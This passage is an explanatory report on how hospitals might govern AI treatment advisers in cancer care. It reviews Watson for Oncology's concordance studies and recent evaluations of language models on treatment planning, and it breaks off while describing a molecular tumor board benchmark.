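# Hospital rules for AI treatment advice: when to consult it, how far to trust it, what to tell patients, and who decides when clinicians disagree

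## What AI treatment advisers are, and what a hospital must decide about them

An AI treatment adviser is software that recommends a treatment, or ranks several, for a particular patient and leaves the decision to people. Clinicians have used such software longest in cancer care. IBM sold the best-known early system, Watson for Oncology, from about 2014 until it withdrew it in 2022. Clinicians and researchers now ask large language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and answer in ordinary language, for the same kind of recommendation.

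An AI treatment adviser takes in a description of the patient: the diagnosis, how far the disease has spread, laboratory and genetic test results, age, general fitness, other illnesses and previous treatment. It returns a treatment or a short ranked list of treatments, usually with some supporting literature. *Challenges and perspectives in use of artificial intelligence to support treatment recommendations* (Duwe, Mercier and colleagues, 2024) describes the intended workflow. Clinicians collect the data and form their own view. The system processes the same data and proposes a treatment, ideally with an explanation. The clinicians weigh the proposal and make the final recommendation.

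A diagnostic system suggests what disease a patient has, and pathologists can often check its answer against a biopsy. Treatment advice is harder to check, because the patient gets one treatment and nobody sees how he or she would have done on another. Some insulin pumps adjust the dose without anyone's approval, but a treatment adviser changes nothing until a clinician acts on its advice.

An AI adviser can also use only the information someone has entered. Wu, Aseem and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, reviewed 59 studies of cancer advisers and found that incomplete records were a recurring problem. In a Dutch evaluation of Oncoguide, a program that follows guidelines as a decision tree, the researchers had to leave out 16.6% of cases for lack of clinical information. The systems in the review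 could not look up a missing result, as specialists in a meeting can.

### Terms from cancer care

The *stage* of a cancer is how far it has spread, from I (small and local) to IV (present in distant organs). At stage IV, treatment usually aims to extend life and reduce symptoms, and seldom to cure. The *line* of a treatment is its place in the sequence. Patients receive first-line treatment first, second-line treatment after the first has failed, and so on. There is less evidence for later lines, and specialists disagree more about the second and third than about the first.

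In many hospitals, surgeons, radiation specialists, drug specialists and others meet as a *tumor board* to agree on a treatment for each patient. British and many European writers call this a multidisciplinary team. Boards are short of time. At Manipal Hospitals in India, a board of 20 physicians typically studied its cases for a week and then discussed them for an hour. One of its doctors estimated that for every case the board discussed, five were not discussed.

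Most studies of treatment advisers report *concordance*, the share of cases in which the system's advice matches what the clinicians chose. The figure depends on whether researchers count only the system's first choice as a match or any option it did not reject. In one small study of stomach cancer, the broader definition raised concordance from 41.5% to 87.7%. Concordance also measures agreement rather than correctness, so a system that copied every choice a board made, including its mistakes, would score perfectly.

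### Watson for Oncology

Reporters at STAT, a health news outlet, investigated IBM's Watson for Oncology in 2017, and Scientific American published their account as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. The system's recommendations came from a couple of dozen doctors at one New York hospital, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, who decided which facts about a patient mattered and what the system should advise for each combination of them. IBM's publicity instead emphasized how much text the system had processed. By December 2015 it had taken in nearly 15 million pages, including more than 200 textbooks, according to *The impact of artificial intelligence in medicine on the future role of the physician* (2019).

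The reporters sat in on a bladder cancer training session with five IBM engineers and three cancer specialists. The doctors worked through scenarios and marked each treatment option green (recommended), orange (for consideration) or red (not recommended). They got stuck on patients whose cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. One specialist said it was hard to know whether an option belonged in green when no randomized trial supported it, but they chose a color anyway. Later sessions used real Memorial Sloan Kettering cases to reinforce the training, but these trained the system on the doctors' preferences, not on whether the patients had lived longer.

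When a user asked for advice, Watson searched for published studies to accompany its recommendation only after reaching that recommendation by other means. The studies did not always match the patient. Taewoo Kang, a breast surgeon in Busan, described asking about patients whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes. Watson sometimes recommended a taxane, a chemotherapy drug he normally reserved for patients whose cancer had spread there, and cited a study of patients in that second group. It gave no explanation that would have let him tell whether the recommendation was an error or a considered judgment.

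Hospitals paid between $200 and $1,000 per patient to use Watson for Oncology. Linking the system to medical records was expensive, so a nurse at Jupiter Medical Center in Florida spent about 90 minutes a week typing in data before clicking a button marked "Ask Watson". Most of the business was in Asia, often through intermediaries. One intermediary, Hangzhou CognitiveCare, announced with IBM that 21 Chinese hospitals would adopt the system (The Cancer Letter, *21 Hospitals Around China Will Adopt Watson for Oncology*, 2016). By the time of the STAT investigation, more than 50 hospitals on five continents had agreements to use it. Best Practice AI's *IBM Health's Watson for Oncology is criticised*, a second-hand source, reports that IBM later claimed 230 hospitals and 84,000 patients.

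Song (2019) noted in *Konyang University Hospital adds Watson for genomic data analysis* that Watson for Oncology was losing popularity in South Korean hospitals by June 2019. Duwe and colleagues report that IBM discontinued it on January 7, 2022, because it had trouble extracting facts from medical records, depended on American guidelines and a single hospital's patients, and did not explain its advice. Two weeks later IBM agreed to sell much of its health data business to an investment firm, Francisco Partners. The buyer's announcement (Francisco Partners, 2022) does not name Watson for Oncology among the products, though some later accounts treat the sale as its end.

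### Language models that look things up

A language model on its own answers from patterns in the text it learned from. That text includes nothing published after a certain date, and the model's treatment advice can contain a plausible but unsupported statement or cite a plausible reference that doesn't exist. Wu and colleagues cite a study of 138 sarcoma cases in which ChatGPT-4o gave generally sensible recommendations but also fabricated some information and differed from the specialists on the order of treatments.

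Retrieval is the usual remedy. The software converts the clinician's question into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with the lists for passages from guidelines and papers, since text on related subjects has similar numbers. It picks the closest passages, often with the help of an ordinary keyword search, and gives them to the model with the question. The model then writes an answer from those passages and cites them. Even a crude version helped in a Spanish study of lung cancer covered by the same review, where ChatGPT-3.5 agreed with the tumor board more often when the researchers put the guidelines into its instructions.

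Retrieval makes updating much easier, because someone can add a new guideline to the collection. Mark Kris, who led Watson's training at Memorial Sloan Kettering, told the reporters that the guidelines for metastatic lung cancer had changed within a week and that his system could not be updated that quickly.

The search can miss the decisive trial, the model can misstate a passage it has found, or the passage can be accurate but concern a different sort of patient, as in Kang's taxane problem. *OpenEvidence Launches EvidenceGrade to Bring Real-Time Source Quality Grading to Clinical AI* (Pennic, 2026) describes a new feature in OpenEvidence, the most widely used clinical tool of this type in the United States, that rates the quality of the literature it cites. The ratings help a doctor tell a strong trial from a weak one, but they don't establish whether the trial applies to a particular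 patient.

### How many clinicians use them

The American Medical Association's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, reports the figure people quote most: 81% of physicians use AI in their practices, up from 38% in 2023. The underlying report, the association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), shows that the 81% combines two groups. Of 1,342 physicians who answered, 72% used at least one of 17 kinds of AI, and another 9% were unsure which kinds their practice offered. The 17 include AI for billing codes, visit notes and translation. The most common use was summarizing research and standards of care, at 39%, while 17% used AI to assist with diagnosis. The report gives no separate figure for advice on treating a particular patient.

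Clinicians' queries provide better evidence on treatment. Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital studied 950,000 American clinicians who used OpenEvidence between January 2024 and June 2026. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that monthly users rose from 355 to 703,265 and that the clinicians submitted some 270 million queries. According to *OpenEvidence* (2026), a French-language commentary on the study, 33.1% of queries concerned treatment and 13.9% concerned diagnosis. That is about 90 million treatment queries. Depending on the specialty, between 35% and 88% of questions fell outside the clinician's own field, where a wrong answer is hardest to spot. Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence, and the study did not measure whether the answers were correct.

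Many of those queries were not requests for advice in the strict sense. *Disclosure Without Control* (Ashoo, 2026) distinguishes a physician who asks a general question about current treatment, without sharing patient details, from one who enters the history, laboratory results and scans and asks for a plan. Only the second is using an AI treatment adviser. This distinction is getting harder to make. *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals* (Hughes, 2026) reported OpenEvidence's announcement on December 3, 2026 that any American hospital could build its platform into the electronic record free of charge. The new version presents evidence in the context of the patient's record.

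The closest available figure for tumor boards' use of AI is a count of studies. The review by Wu and colleagues covers 59, of which 15 tested language models, each on between 10 and 171 patients. The models tested, such as ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Opus, are now several generations old. Ethan Cerami, a data scientist at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, said in The ASCO Post's *Four Ways AI Is Transforming Patient Care* that generative AI for treatment recommendations "remains largely a research question". That is probably a fair description of formal programs, but it seems at odds with the 90 million treatment questions. A hospital that writes rules only for the software it has bought will miss most of its doctors' use of AI.

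### Four decisions, one patient

A hospital has to settle when clinicians should consult the adviser, how far to trust it, whether to tell the patient, and who decides when the adviser and the clinicians disagree. A committee that took these questions one at a time would get into trouble, because each answer limits the others.

A hypothetical 71-year-old man has stage IV stomach cancer that has spread to his liver. First-line chemotherapy controlled the cancer for six months but has stopped working. He gets short of breath on the stairs and has told his oncologist that he wants to spend as few days as possible in hospital. She favors a single drug, but the AI adviser ranks a two-drug combination first.

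If the hospital runs the adviser on every patient before the tumor board meets, the board starts its discussion with the recommended drug combination already on the screen, and an oncologist who disagrees has to argue against it. The board therefore needs to know beforehand how reliable the adviser's ranking is for, say, second-line treatment of stomach cancer. If the board writes down its own plan before consulting the adviser, the advice serves as a check, and the hospital can accept a less reliable system. But any disagreement then appears after the board has made up its mind, so someone needs the authority to reopen the case.

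Suppose the hospital has reviewed the evidence and trusts the adviser only for first-line treatment. The sensible rule is not to ask it for a plan for this man, though his oncologist might still use it to find papers. No disagreement arises, and there is little to tell him. A hospital with more confidence in the system would treat her choice of the single drug as an override, a decision against the system's recommendation, and would probably want a reason in the notes. Her reason is that nobody entered his breathlessness or his wishes into the system.

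The patient can use the software's advice only if his clinician tells him about it before treatment begins. If she lays out both options while the choice is open, his dislike of days at the hospital may well settle it, and he will have resolved the disagreement himself. She therefore has to consult the software before his appointment. She also has to be able to say how much weight its ranking deserves, which she cannot do if her hospital never worked that out.

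The rule on disagreements affects how many patients the hospital can use the adviser for. If the oncologist has the last word, the hospital can run it for everybody. If every disagreement goes back to the board, a hospital with 600 patients a year and disagreement on one in five would add 120 rehearings, more than two a week, to a list the board may already be failing to get through. Such a hospital would have to consult the adviser on fewer patients or stop sending minor disagreements back to the board.

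All of this assumes that the hospital has an oncologist. Scientific American reported that UB Songdo Hospital in the Mongolian capital had none when it used Watson, and that its doctors followed Watson's suggestions nearly 100% of the time. Our patient would very likely have received the combination there. A written rule giving his doctor the final decision would have made little difference, because the doctor had no second opinion to compare with Watson's. The quality of his care would have depended almost entirely on whether the hospital was right to trust the advice.

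## How often Watson for Oncology agreed with specialists, cancer by cancer

IBM has withdrawn Watson for Oncology, and hospitals can't use its figures to judge current systems, but those figures were the first large record of how one system performed across many cancers. For several years doctors, mostly in Asia, entered thousands of cases into Watson and compared its choices with their own. Oehring, Ramasetti and colleagues (2023), in *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence*, list a Chinese hospital where Watson agreed with the doctors on 12% of stomach cancers and 96% of ovarian cancers, so a single rule on how far to trust it could hardly have suited both.

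### Nine studies and two definitions

Zhou, Zeng and Li (2021), in *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application*, combined nine nonrandomized studies covering 2,463 patients. Four studies came from China, three from South Korea and two from India. In each, staff entered patients' details into Watson, and researchers checked how it rated the treatment that the tumor board or treating doctors had chosen.

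The looser definition of agreement counts the doctors' choice as a match if Watson rated it "recommended" or "for consideration", while the stricter one counts only "recommended". Zhou and colleagues report 81.52% agreement on the looser definition and 52.74% on the stricter one, a gap of almost 30 points from largely the same patients. The 81.52% figure covers eight studies and 1,807 patients, because the ninth, a Korean study of 656 colon cancers, did not report "for consideration" separately. That figure doesn't match the paper's own table, where the counts add up to 1,522 matches, or 84.2%.

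The table below gives the rates by cancer and stage. The P value is the probability of a gap between stages at least this large if stage made no difference. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when its P value is below 0.05. Patient numbers and P values are for the looser definition.

| Cancer | Patients | Stages I–III | Stage IV | P value | Stages I–III, "recommended" only | Stage IV, "recommended" only |
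|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 890 | 90.62% | 81.82% | 0.001 | 63.17% | 53.33% |
| Colorectal | 398 | 91.21% | 74.84% | <0.0001 | 59.73% | 42.43% |
| Colon only | 181 | 86.21% | 73.40% | 0.04 | 54.35% | 41.42% |
| Rectal only | 148 | 94.34% | 78.57% | 0.17 | 90.57% | 59.52% |
| Stomach | 107 | 68.75% | 41.86% | 0.07 | 39.06% | 16.28% |
| Lung | 374 | 63.01% | 90.79% | 0.08 | 26.71% | 42.54% |
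| All, including ovarian and cervical | 1,807 | 86.00% | 80.78% | 0.20 | 56.46% | 44.40% |

Zhou and colleagues overstate some of these gaps. In their abstract, they report that agreement was higher in stages I–III than in stage IV, except in lung cancer, where it was lower, and they give "P < 0.05" for this finding. Neither the overall gap nor the lung gap is significant at that level. In the text, they also call the stomach gap significant at P = 0.07. The 95% confidence interval for the stomach odds ratio is 0.86 to 111.5, which is compatible with anything from no difference to a very large one. On the looser definition, only the gaps for breast cancer, colorectal cancer and colon cancer alone are significant. On the stricter definition, the breast gap is no longer significant (P = 0.37), while the rectal and stomach gaps become significant.

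The later review casts further doubt on the breast result. Oehring and colleagues covered 31 studies, 23 of them on Watson, and found the reverse pattern in breast cancer, with 72.8% agreement in stages I–II and 84.1% in stages III–IV. Much of the contradiction probably arises because the two teams divided early from late cancers differently. In the Indian study that supplies 638 of the 890 breast patients in the table, agreement was 80% in stage I, 97% in stage II, 95% in stage III and 86% in stage IV. A later Chinese study found 49%, 91% and 93% for the first three stages and 27.5% for cancer that had spread to distant organs. Agreement was highest in the middle stages, so whichever group includes stage III looks better.

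The 93% overall rate in that Indian study may also overstate Watson's agreement with specialists. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team*, mention a breast cancer study, apparently the same one, in which agreement reached 93% only after a second blinded review of the cases where doctors and Watson had first differed.

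The overall agreement rate for stomach cancer was 58% across 107 patients, but it differed widely between the two hospitals that treated them. At Gil Medical Center in South Korea, Watson rated the doctors' choice acceptable for 57 of 65 patients (88%), compared with about 5 of 42 (12%) at the Chinese hospital. For a patient like the 71-year-old man with stage IV stomach cancer, a committee would have had a stage IV rate of 41.86%, based on 43 people. The stage IV rate at the Chinese hospital was 6%.

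Some of the agreement in Korea may have come from doctors following Watson's advice. Choi, Chung and colleagues (2019) write in *Concordance Rate between Clinicians and Watson for Oncology* that the board at Gil referred to Watson's options when making its final decision, although they also say it had reviewed the cases earlier. Scientific American reported that patients there sat in a room with five doctors and a television showing Watson's display. The head of the program said it would be humiliating for a senior doctor to keep pushing a different treatment against the data on that screen.

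### Why the rates varied

Much of the disagreement on stomach cancer was over S-1, a chemotherapy capsule that Korean and Chinese doctors routinely use but American doctors do not normally prescribe for this cancer. Choi and colleagues reviewed the 38 patients for whom the Korean board had not taken Watson's top choice. Nineteen of them received S-1 alone after surgery. Watson's top choice for 13 of the 19 was chemotherapy with radiation, which is American practice, and for the other six it was a different pair of drugs. Only two of the 38 disagreements arose because Watson had failed to account for something in a complicated medical history.

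Tian and colleagues found much the same in 235 patients at a hospital in Qingdao, China, where Watson agreed with the board in 54.5% of cases. Of the 107 disagreements, 55 involved S-1 combined with oxaliplatin, a combination missing from Watson's list. Adding it would have raised agreement to 77.9%.

Disagreement over lung cancer had its own local causes. Zhou and colleagues describe a Chinese study in which Watson's acceptable options left out icotinib and Endostar, two drugs commonly used in China. Including them would have raised agreement from 65.8% to 93.2%. Watson also recommended giving chemotherapy and radiation at the same time, but up to 67% of the Chinese patients had them one after the other because their doctors thought they would tolerate simultaneous treatment badly. Doctors use simultaneous treatment mainly before the cancer has spread to distant organs, which probably explains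 much of the odd lung pattern in the table. In the Chinese study, agreement was 42% in stage III and 89% in stage IV.

Money and drug approvals also lowered the agreement rates. Three of the Korean stomach cancer patients refused a drug Watson recommended, because national insurance did not cover it. Scientific American described a Korean breast cancer study in which the insurer did not pay for the treatment Watson recommended most often. Watson advised trastuzumab for one type of breast cancer, but Chinese doctors often had to start with chemotherapy alone because patients could not afford the drug. In such cases, the doctors may have thought Watson's choice was medically better but been unable to give it.

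Other disagreements would have arisen in any country. Watson ruled out a standard drug combination for one colon cancer patient because a blood test suggested poor kidney function. The board suspected the abnormality was temporary, repeated the test a week later, and gave the drugs when the result was normal enough. A lung cancer patient had active tuberculosis, and standard chemotherapy and radiation could have made it spread rapidly, so the doctors treated the infection first.

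Watson's training reflected the preferences of one New York hospital, Memorial Sloan Kettering, which may have affected how often even American specialists agreed with it. McNamara, Goldberg and colleagues (2019), in *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence*, asked three breast cancer specialists in New Jersey to choose treatments for 88 patients. The one who had worked at Memorial Sloan Kettering five years earlier picked Watson's "recommended" option 84% of the time, compared with 75% for her colleagues. The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.1), and three doctors are too few to settle the question. Overall, Watson classed 12% of the specialists' choices as "not recommended", and seven of the 88 cases produced 59% of those conflicts. Those seven included women in their seventies with early cancers, for whom Watson advised chemotherapy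 and some of the specialists preferred hormone treatment.

At Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen, oncologists agreed with Watson in only about 33% of cases in an unpublished test, and the hospital dropped the project. Leif Jensen, who directed the center that included the oncology department, said Watson gave too much weight to American studies and too little to large European and international ones. If he was right, the low figure was evidence against Watson. But a hospital with outdated practices could get an equally low figure with a perfect adviser, so the percentage alone could not show whether the problem was Watson's advice or the hospital's own practice.

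### Who was right when they disagreed

Oncologists at Bumrungrad International Hospital in Bangkok came closest to answering this. In *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions*, Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues (2021) paired 313 treatments that patients had received with Watson's recommendations. Where the two differed, a panel of experienced cancer specialists judged both without knowing which came from Watson. The researchers included only cases where Watson's option was available in Thailand, which removed one of the main causes of disagreement elsewhere.

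In 219 pairs, the two treatments were identical or the panel found both acceptable. The panel rejected only Watson's treatment in 47 pairs, only the clinicians' in 19, and both in 28. Overall, it rejected Watson's treatment in 24% of pairs and the clinicians' in 15%.

The split by cancer matters more to a hospital than the total:

| Cancer | Pairs | Identical or both acceptable | Only Watson's option unacceptable | Only the clinicians' option unacceptable | Both unacceptable |
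|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 126 | 75 | 18 | 15 | 18 |
| Colon | 70 | 59 | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| Lung | 88 | 60 | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Rectal | 29 | 25 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Breast cancer had the lowest share of acceptable pairs, but when the panel rejected only one option, it rejected Watson's almost as often as the clinicians'. Lung cancer had a higher share, but the panel rejected only Watson's option nearly five times as often as it rejected only the clinicians'. A hospital that ranked cancers by agreement would have trusted Watson more for lung cancer than for breast cancer, although this evidence supports the opposite ranking.

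The panel often cited the patient's age. It judged the chemotherapy Watson recommended too toxic for a 75-year-old with stage II lung cancer. In another case, it preferred Watson's recommendation of chemotherapy for a 70-year-old with stage IV lung cancer whose clinicians had given only palliative radiation.

IBM paid for the study. The panel worked at Bumrungrad, and "acceptable" meant consistent with practice there, which favored the hospital's own clinicians over Watson. The panel never reviewed the 166 identical pairs, so it could not have found a false confirmation, a case in which the clinician and the system agree and both are wrong.

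Agreement rates also leave out patients for whom Watson had no advice. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Using Artificial Intelligence (Watson for Oncology) for Treatment Recommendations*, excluded 33 of 182 patients because Watson gave no advice for some lung cancers, including certain genetically driven ones that had progressed during treatment. Counting those 33 as disagreements would lower the agreement rate from 65.8% to about 54%.

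A hospital could raise agreement by having Watson updated to match its own practices. During the Shanghai study reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy* (2021), Aikemu, Xue and colleagues sent corrections to IBM's side, and agreement rose in most treatment groups as updates arrived. Some of those corrections filled real gaps. But the manager of the Watson program at Bumrungrad told reporters that his doctors saw little point in getting back the guidance they had just put in.

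### Agreement and survival

Two Chinese studies also looked at survival, and both found that patients lived longer when their treatment matched Watson's advice. In each study, doctors entered the patients' details into Watson after treatment, so its advice cannot have influenced their care. The patients whose treatment matched may have lived longer because they received better treatment or because they were healthier to begin with.

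In the Qingdao study of 235 stomach cancer patients, average survival was 30.0 months when Watson agreed with the specialists and 16.4 months when it did not. In the agreement group, 21% of patients started with stage I or II cancer, against 8% in the disagreement group. When Tian and colleagues adjusted for stage, the hazard ratio, which compares death rates over time, moved only from 0.312 to 0.374, so stage as they recorded it explains little of the survival gap. (Their abstract gives 0.312 as if it were the adjusted figure.) But stage is a coarse measure, and their model did not include the most extensive category of lymph node spread, which was more common in the disagreement group (52% against 38%).

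The model also left out fitness. That omission may matter less than it seems, because recorded fitness scores were similar in the two groups and slightly better where Watson and the board disagreed. The S-1 combination is a stronger reason for doubt. It accounted for 55 of the 107 disagreements, and Tian and colleagues cite evidence that it works about as well as the alternative Watson offered. If so, about half the disagreement group received an equivalent treatment, and treatment choice is unlikely to explain such a large gap in survival. In stage IV, survival did not differ significantly between the groups.

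Mao, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and Multidisciplinary Teams in Colorectal Cancer*, studied 175 patients in Wenzhou. Patients whose treatment differed from Watson's advice had 2.8 times the death rate of the rest. Cancer stage clearly confounds this comparison, because agreement fell from 87.5% in stage I to 47.1% in stage IV. They call disagreement an independent risk factor but do not list what their survival model adjusted for, and they report no fitness scores. They say some disagreements arose because patients had other illnesses, little social support or a wish to avoid chemotherapy. Frail people who skip chemotherapy tend to die sooner regardless of what the software advised.

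Aikemu and colleagues saw the same pattern in 250 colorectal cancer patients but interpreted it more cautiously. They thought older age and more complicated disease were probably crucial reasons for the worse survival of patients on whom Watson and the board disagreed.

### Decisions that changed after Watson's advice

An adviser helps a competent board mainly by changing some of its decisions for the better. *A prospective blinded study of 1000 cases*, by Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues, examined how often a board at Manipal Hospitals in India changed its decisions after seeing Watson's advice. The board chose a treatment for each of 1,000 breast, lung and colorectal cancers, then saw Watson's recommendation with the supporting evidence and reconsidered. It changed 136 decisions (13.6%). The board attributed 55% of the changes to recent evidence for newer treatments, 30% to a better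 personalized alternative and 15% to new insights from genetic and clinical data.

In *As IBM Moves Forward, Study Finds Promise in Watson Health Decision-Making* (Spike, 2019), an IBM executive said this was a large number of patients for an expert center. It is, but nobody outside the board judged whether the new decisions were better, and the researchers did not report how the patients fared. The study also had no comparison group, and a board that reviewed 1,000 cases a second time without the software would presumably change some of its decisions too.

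The abstract's numbers are also hard to reconcile, because 92% agreement leaves 80 disagreements, yet the board changed 136 decisions. The abstract doesn't explain the difference. The researchers may have counted agreement after the changes, or the board may sometimes have moved from an option Watson rated "for consideration" to one Watson recommended.

Other specialists changed their minds less often. Oehring and colleagues describe a study in which ten oncologists changed 5% of their breast cancer decisions after seeing Watson's options. In New Jersey, McNamara and colleagues found that breast specialists changed 6.4% of their decisions, while oncologists who mainly treated other cancers changed 39%. In the second group, the share of choices that Watson rated acceptable rose from 75.5% to 95.3%. McNamara and colleagues counted that as an improvement in treatment decisions, but they judged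 the decisions against Watson's own advice.

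## How far to trust today's systems for each cancer type

Researchers have tested many language models on cancer treatment since Watson's withdrawal. The models did best at choosing a first treatment when guidelines give a clear answer. They did worse on second-line treatment, staging, and cases where the right next step was to order another test. The tests below assessed written treatment plans and did not measure whether patients did better. Every model in these tests is at least a generation behind the best now on sale.

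### Breast cancer

The largest study of a single decision concerns early breast cancer that grows in response to hormones and does not overproduce a protein called HER2. After surgery, these patients normally take hormone treatment, and their clinicians must decide whether to add chemotherapy. Oncotype DX, a test of gene activity in the tumor, helps them decide. Buonaiuto, Caltavituro and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Large Language Model Decision Making*, gave GPT-4o the details of 844 patients and compared its advice with the clinicians' decisions before and after the test.

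GPT-4o's agreement with the clinicians rose from 68% of patients before the test to 93% afterward in one group, and from 70% to 90% in the other. Much of that rise probably comes from the test, because its score largely decides the treatment. The earlier disagreement isn't simply evidence against the model, because in the larger group its initial chemotherapy rate was closer to the final one. Clinicians first recommended chemotherapy for 58% of those patients and GPT-4o for 38%, and both recommended it for 24% once they had the scores.

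GPT-4o was less accurate at predicting which tumors were high-risk. For postmenopausal women in the larger group, its accuracy on these tumors was 43% according to the abstract and 62% according to the detailed results. At either rate, a hospital that relied on the model instead of the test would have missed many of the women most likely to need chemotherapy. Up to 28% of cases had at least one faulty reference, even where the recommendation was reasonable.

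*Agentic systems for breast cancer treatment recommendations* (de Almeida, Borges and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models still left out a good deal when they had to write the whole plan. The study used 72 cases from a clinic in Curitiba, Brazil, 18 from each stage. An AI model with access to the oncologists' real decisions wrote the grading criteria, and an AI grader applied them. The best system, Claude Opus 4.8 directing several sub-agents with literature search and a fact-checker, earned 59% of the available points.

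Average scores across all the systems fell from 55% in stage I to 44% in stage III, then rose to 53% in stage IV. Watson had shown roughly the opposite pattern, agreeing with specialists most in the middle stages. With 18 cases per stage, though, the gap between stages I and III could easily be chance. Better evidence comes from an oncologist who checked ten plans by Gemini 3.5 Flash and found 75 errors, including 15 wrong or imprecise recommendations and 12 missing ones.

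### Lung cancer

Some lung cancers grow because of a mutation in a gene called EGFR, and several drugs target it. In HMP Global Learning Network's *Artificial Intelligence in Oncology* (2026), Chinmay Jani of the University of Miami described a test of AI treatment advice for stage IV patients with this mutation. His team tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok, OpenEvidence and a guideline tool from the American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO). They wrote six first-line and six second-line cases with four treatment options each, and compared the systems' rankings of the options with the opinions of five lung cancer specialists.

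The ASCO tool did best in first-line treatment, with about 80% agreement. In second-line treatment, no system got above about 49%. The best system was probably still doing better than guessing, since a random pick among four options would match only about a quarter of the time, though Jani likened the result to a coin flip.

The ASCO tool runs on Gemini and beat Gemini alone, which suggests that access to the guidelines explains much of its advantage. Reliance on guidelines would also help explain the drop in second-line treatment, where the choice depends on which drug the patient has already taken and how the cancer became resistant to it, and where new trials come out faster than guidelines are updated. A drop is believable, but six cases per line of treatment are too few to estimate either percentage precisely.

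### Colorectal and nasopharyngeal cancer

The most useful test for a hospital to copy is in colorectal cancer. In *An agentic generative large language model for treatment planning of colorectal cancer*, Lyu, Peng and colleagues (2026) built a model called GatorOnco at the University of Florida. They trained it on the university's own medical records and let it search current guidelines. Five oncologists then rated treatment plans for 79 real patients on a scale of 1 to 5, without knowing whether each plan came from GatorOnco, a general-purpose Llama model or the hospital's oncologists.

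GatorOnco scored 4.09 for correctness and the oncologists 4.11. Both scored 4.22 for safety, while Llama scored 2.72. This is good evidence that a specialized system can write acceptable colorectal plans at the hospital that trained it, but weaker evidence about other hospitals, whose notes and practices differ. The graders also found GatorOnco's plans easier to read than the clinic notes, so they may have guessed which plans the system wrote. A system could also average 4.22 for safety and still write a few dangerous plans.

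Models did much worse on harder colorectal cases. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, asked nine models to choose drugs for 419 patients from published case reports. The best model matched the treating doctors' choice in 34% of cases. Journals tend to publish unusual cases, so a model could be marked wrong for recommending the standard treatment. It is harder to excuse the 6% of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended at least one drug that the reference answer ruled out as contraindicated.

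The same researchers wrote 1,586 questions from American guidelines for 69 types of cancer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, with 37% of its answers fully correct, and on 36% of the questions no model was fully correct. The scores are low, but for about 84% of the questions the expected answer involved asking for more information before acting, such as when nobody has tested a patient's metastatic colorectal cancer for the mutations that decide which drugs can work. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview committed to a treatment too early on about 21% of the questions, compared with 4% to 8% for the other seven models. A hospital can therefore trust these models more when staff have checked that the record is complete.

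Staging needs a similar check. Nasopharyngeal cancer starts behind the nose, and doctors treat it mainly with radiation. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care*, tested 30 models on the records of 405 Chinese patients with this cancer. GPT-5.1 scored about 94 out of 100 for treatment decisions but 54 for staging. No model scored above 56 for staging, and Gemini 3.1, the best at it, scored only 69 for treatment. For this cancer at least, specialists should determine the stage and enter it themselves.

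### Tumor boards and hard cases

Tumor boards often discuss patients whom guidelines don't fit. Li, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *OpenTumorBoard*, collected 611 cases from board meetings posted on YouTube and had language models simulate the discussions. An AI judge compared the models' conclusions with the real ones, and the best model scored 2.78 out of 5. In one recording, a board was considering more radiation for a man with prostate cancer until the radiation oncologist pointed out that the patient had already received a large dose. The board chose monitoring instead. A low score means only that a model's conclusion differed from the board's, but in a case like this one, following different advice could seriously harm the patient.

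*AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 190 hard cases from all of medicine, taken from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each model played a panel of up to five specialists, and an AI judge scored the final reports from 0 to 3. GPT-5.6-Sol scored highest, at 2.77. Across all eight models, reports in a structured format averaged 2.74 for managing the patient and 2.13 for safety. The judge's safety scores differed from physicians' by about a point on average, so 2.13 is a rough figure at best.

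The simulated panels ended in unanimous agreement 97.8% of the time, and longer discussions did not lead to better reports. A hospital shouldn't treat agreement among several copies of one model as a second opinion.

### Evidence from diagnosis

*Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes a study of AI diagnosis that appeared in *Science* on October 22, 2026. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time, against 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

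Some of this diagnostic skill should carry over to treatment. A patient with the wrong diagnosis will usually get the wrong treatment, and a system good at choosing the next test may also notice that a tumor needs genetic testing. But each of Microsoft's cases had a known diagnosis to score against, while a treatment plan may have several acceptable answers, and the best one can depend on the patient's wishes or on which drugs the hospital can get. Microsoft also compared its system with generalists, and a cancer adviser has to be useful to specialists. In the nasopharyngeal study, GPT-5.1 scored 95 for diagnosis but 54 for staging, so a hospital can't assume that skill at one step extends to the next.

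### Oncologists disagree about the right answer

In *OpenMTB-Audit*, Ashrafi, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied advice for molecular tumor boards, which choose drugs according to a tumor's mutations. They wrote 500 artificial lung cancer cases, each with a proposed drug. Each case had a reference label of "supported", "partially supported", "unsupported" or "insufficient information". "Partially supported" meant that the drug suited the mutation but something about the patient, such as very poor fitness, called for an oncologist's review.

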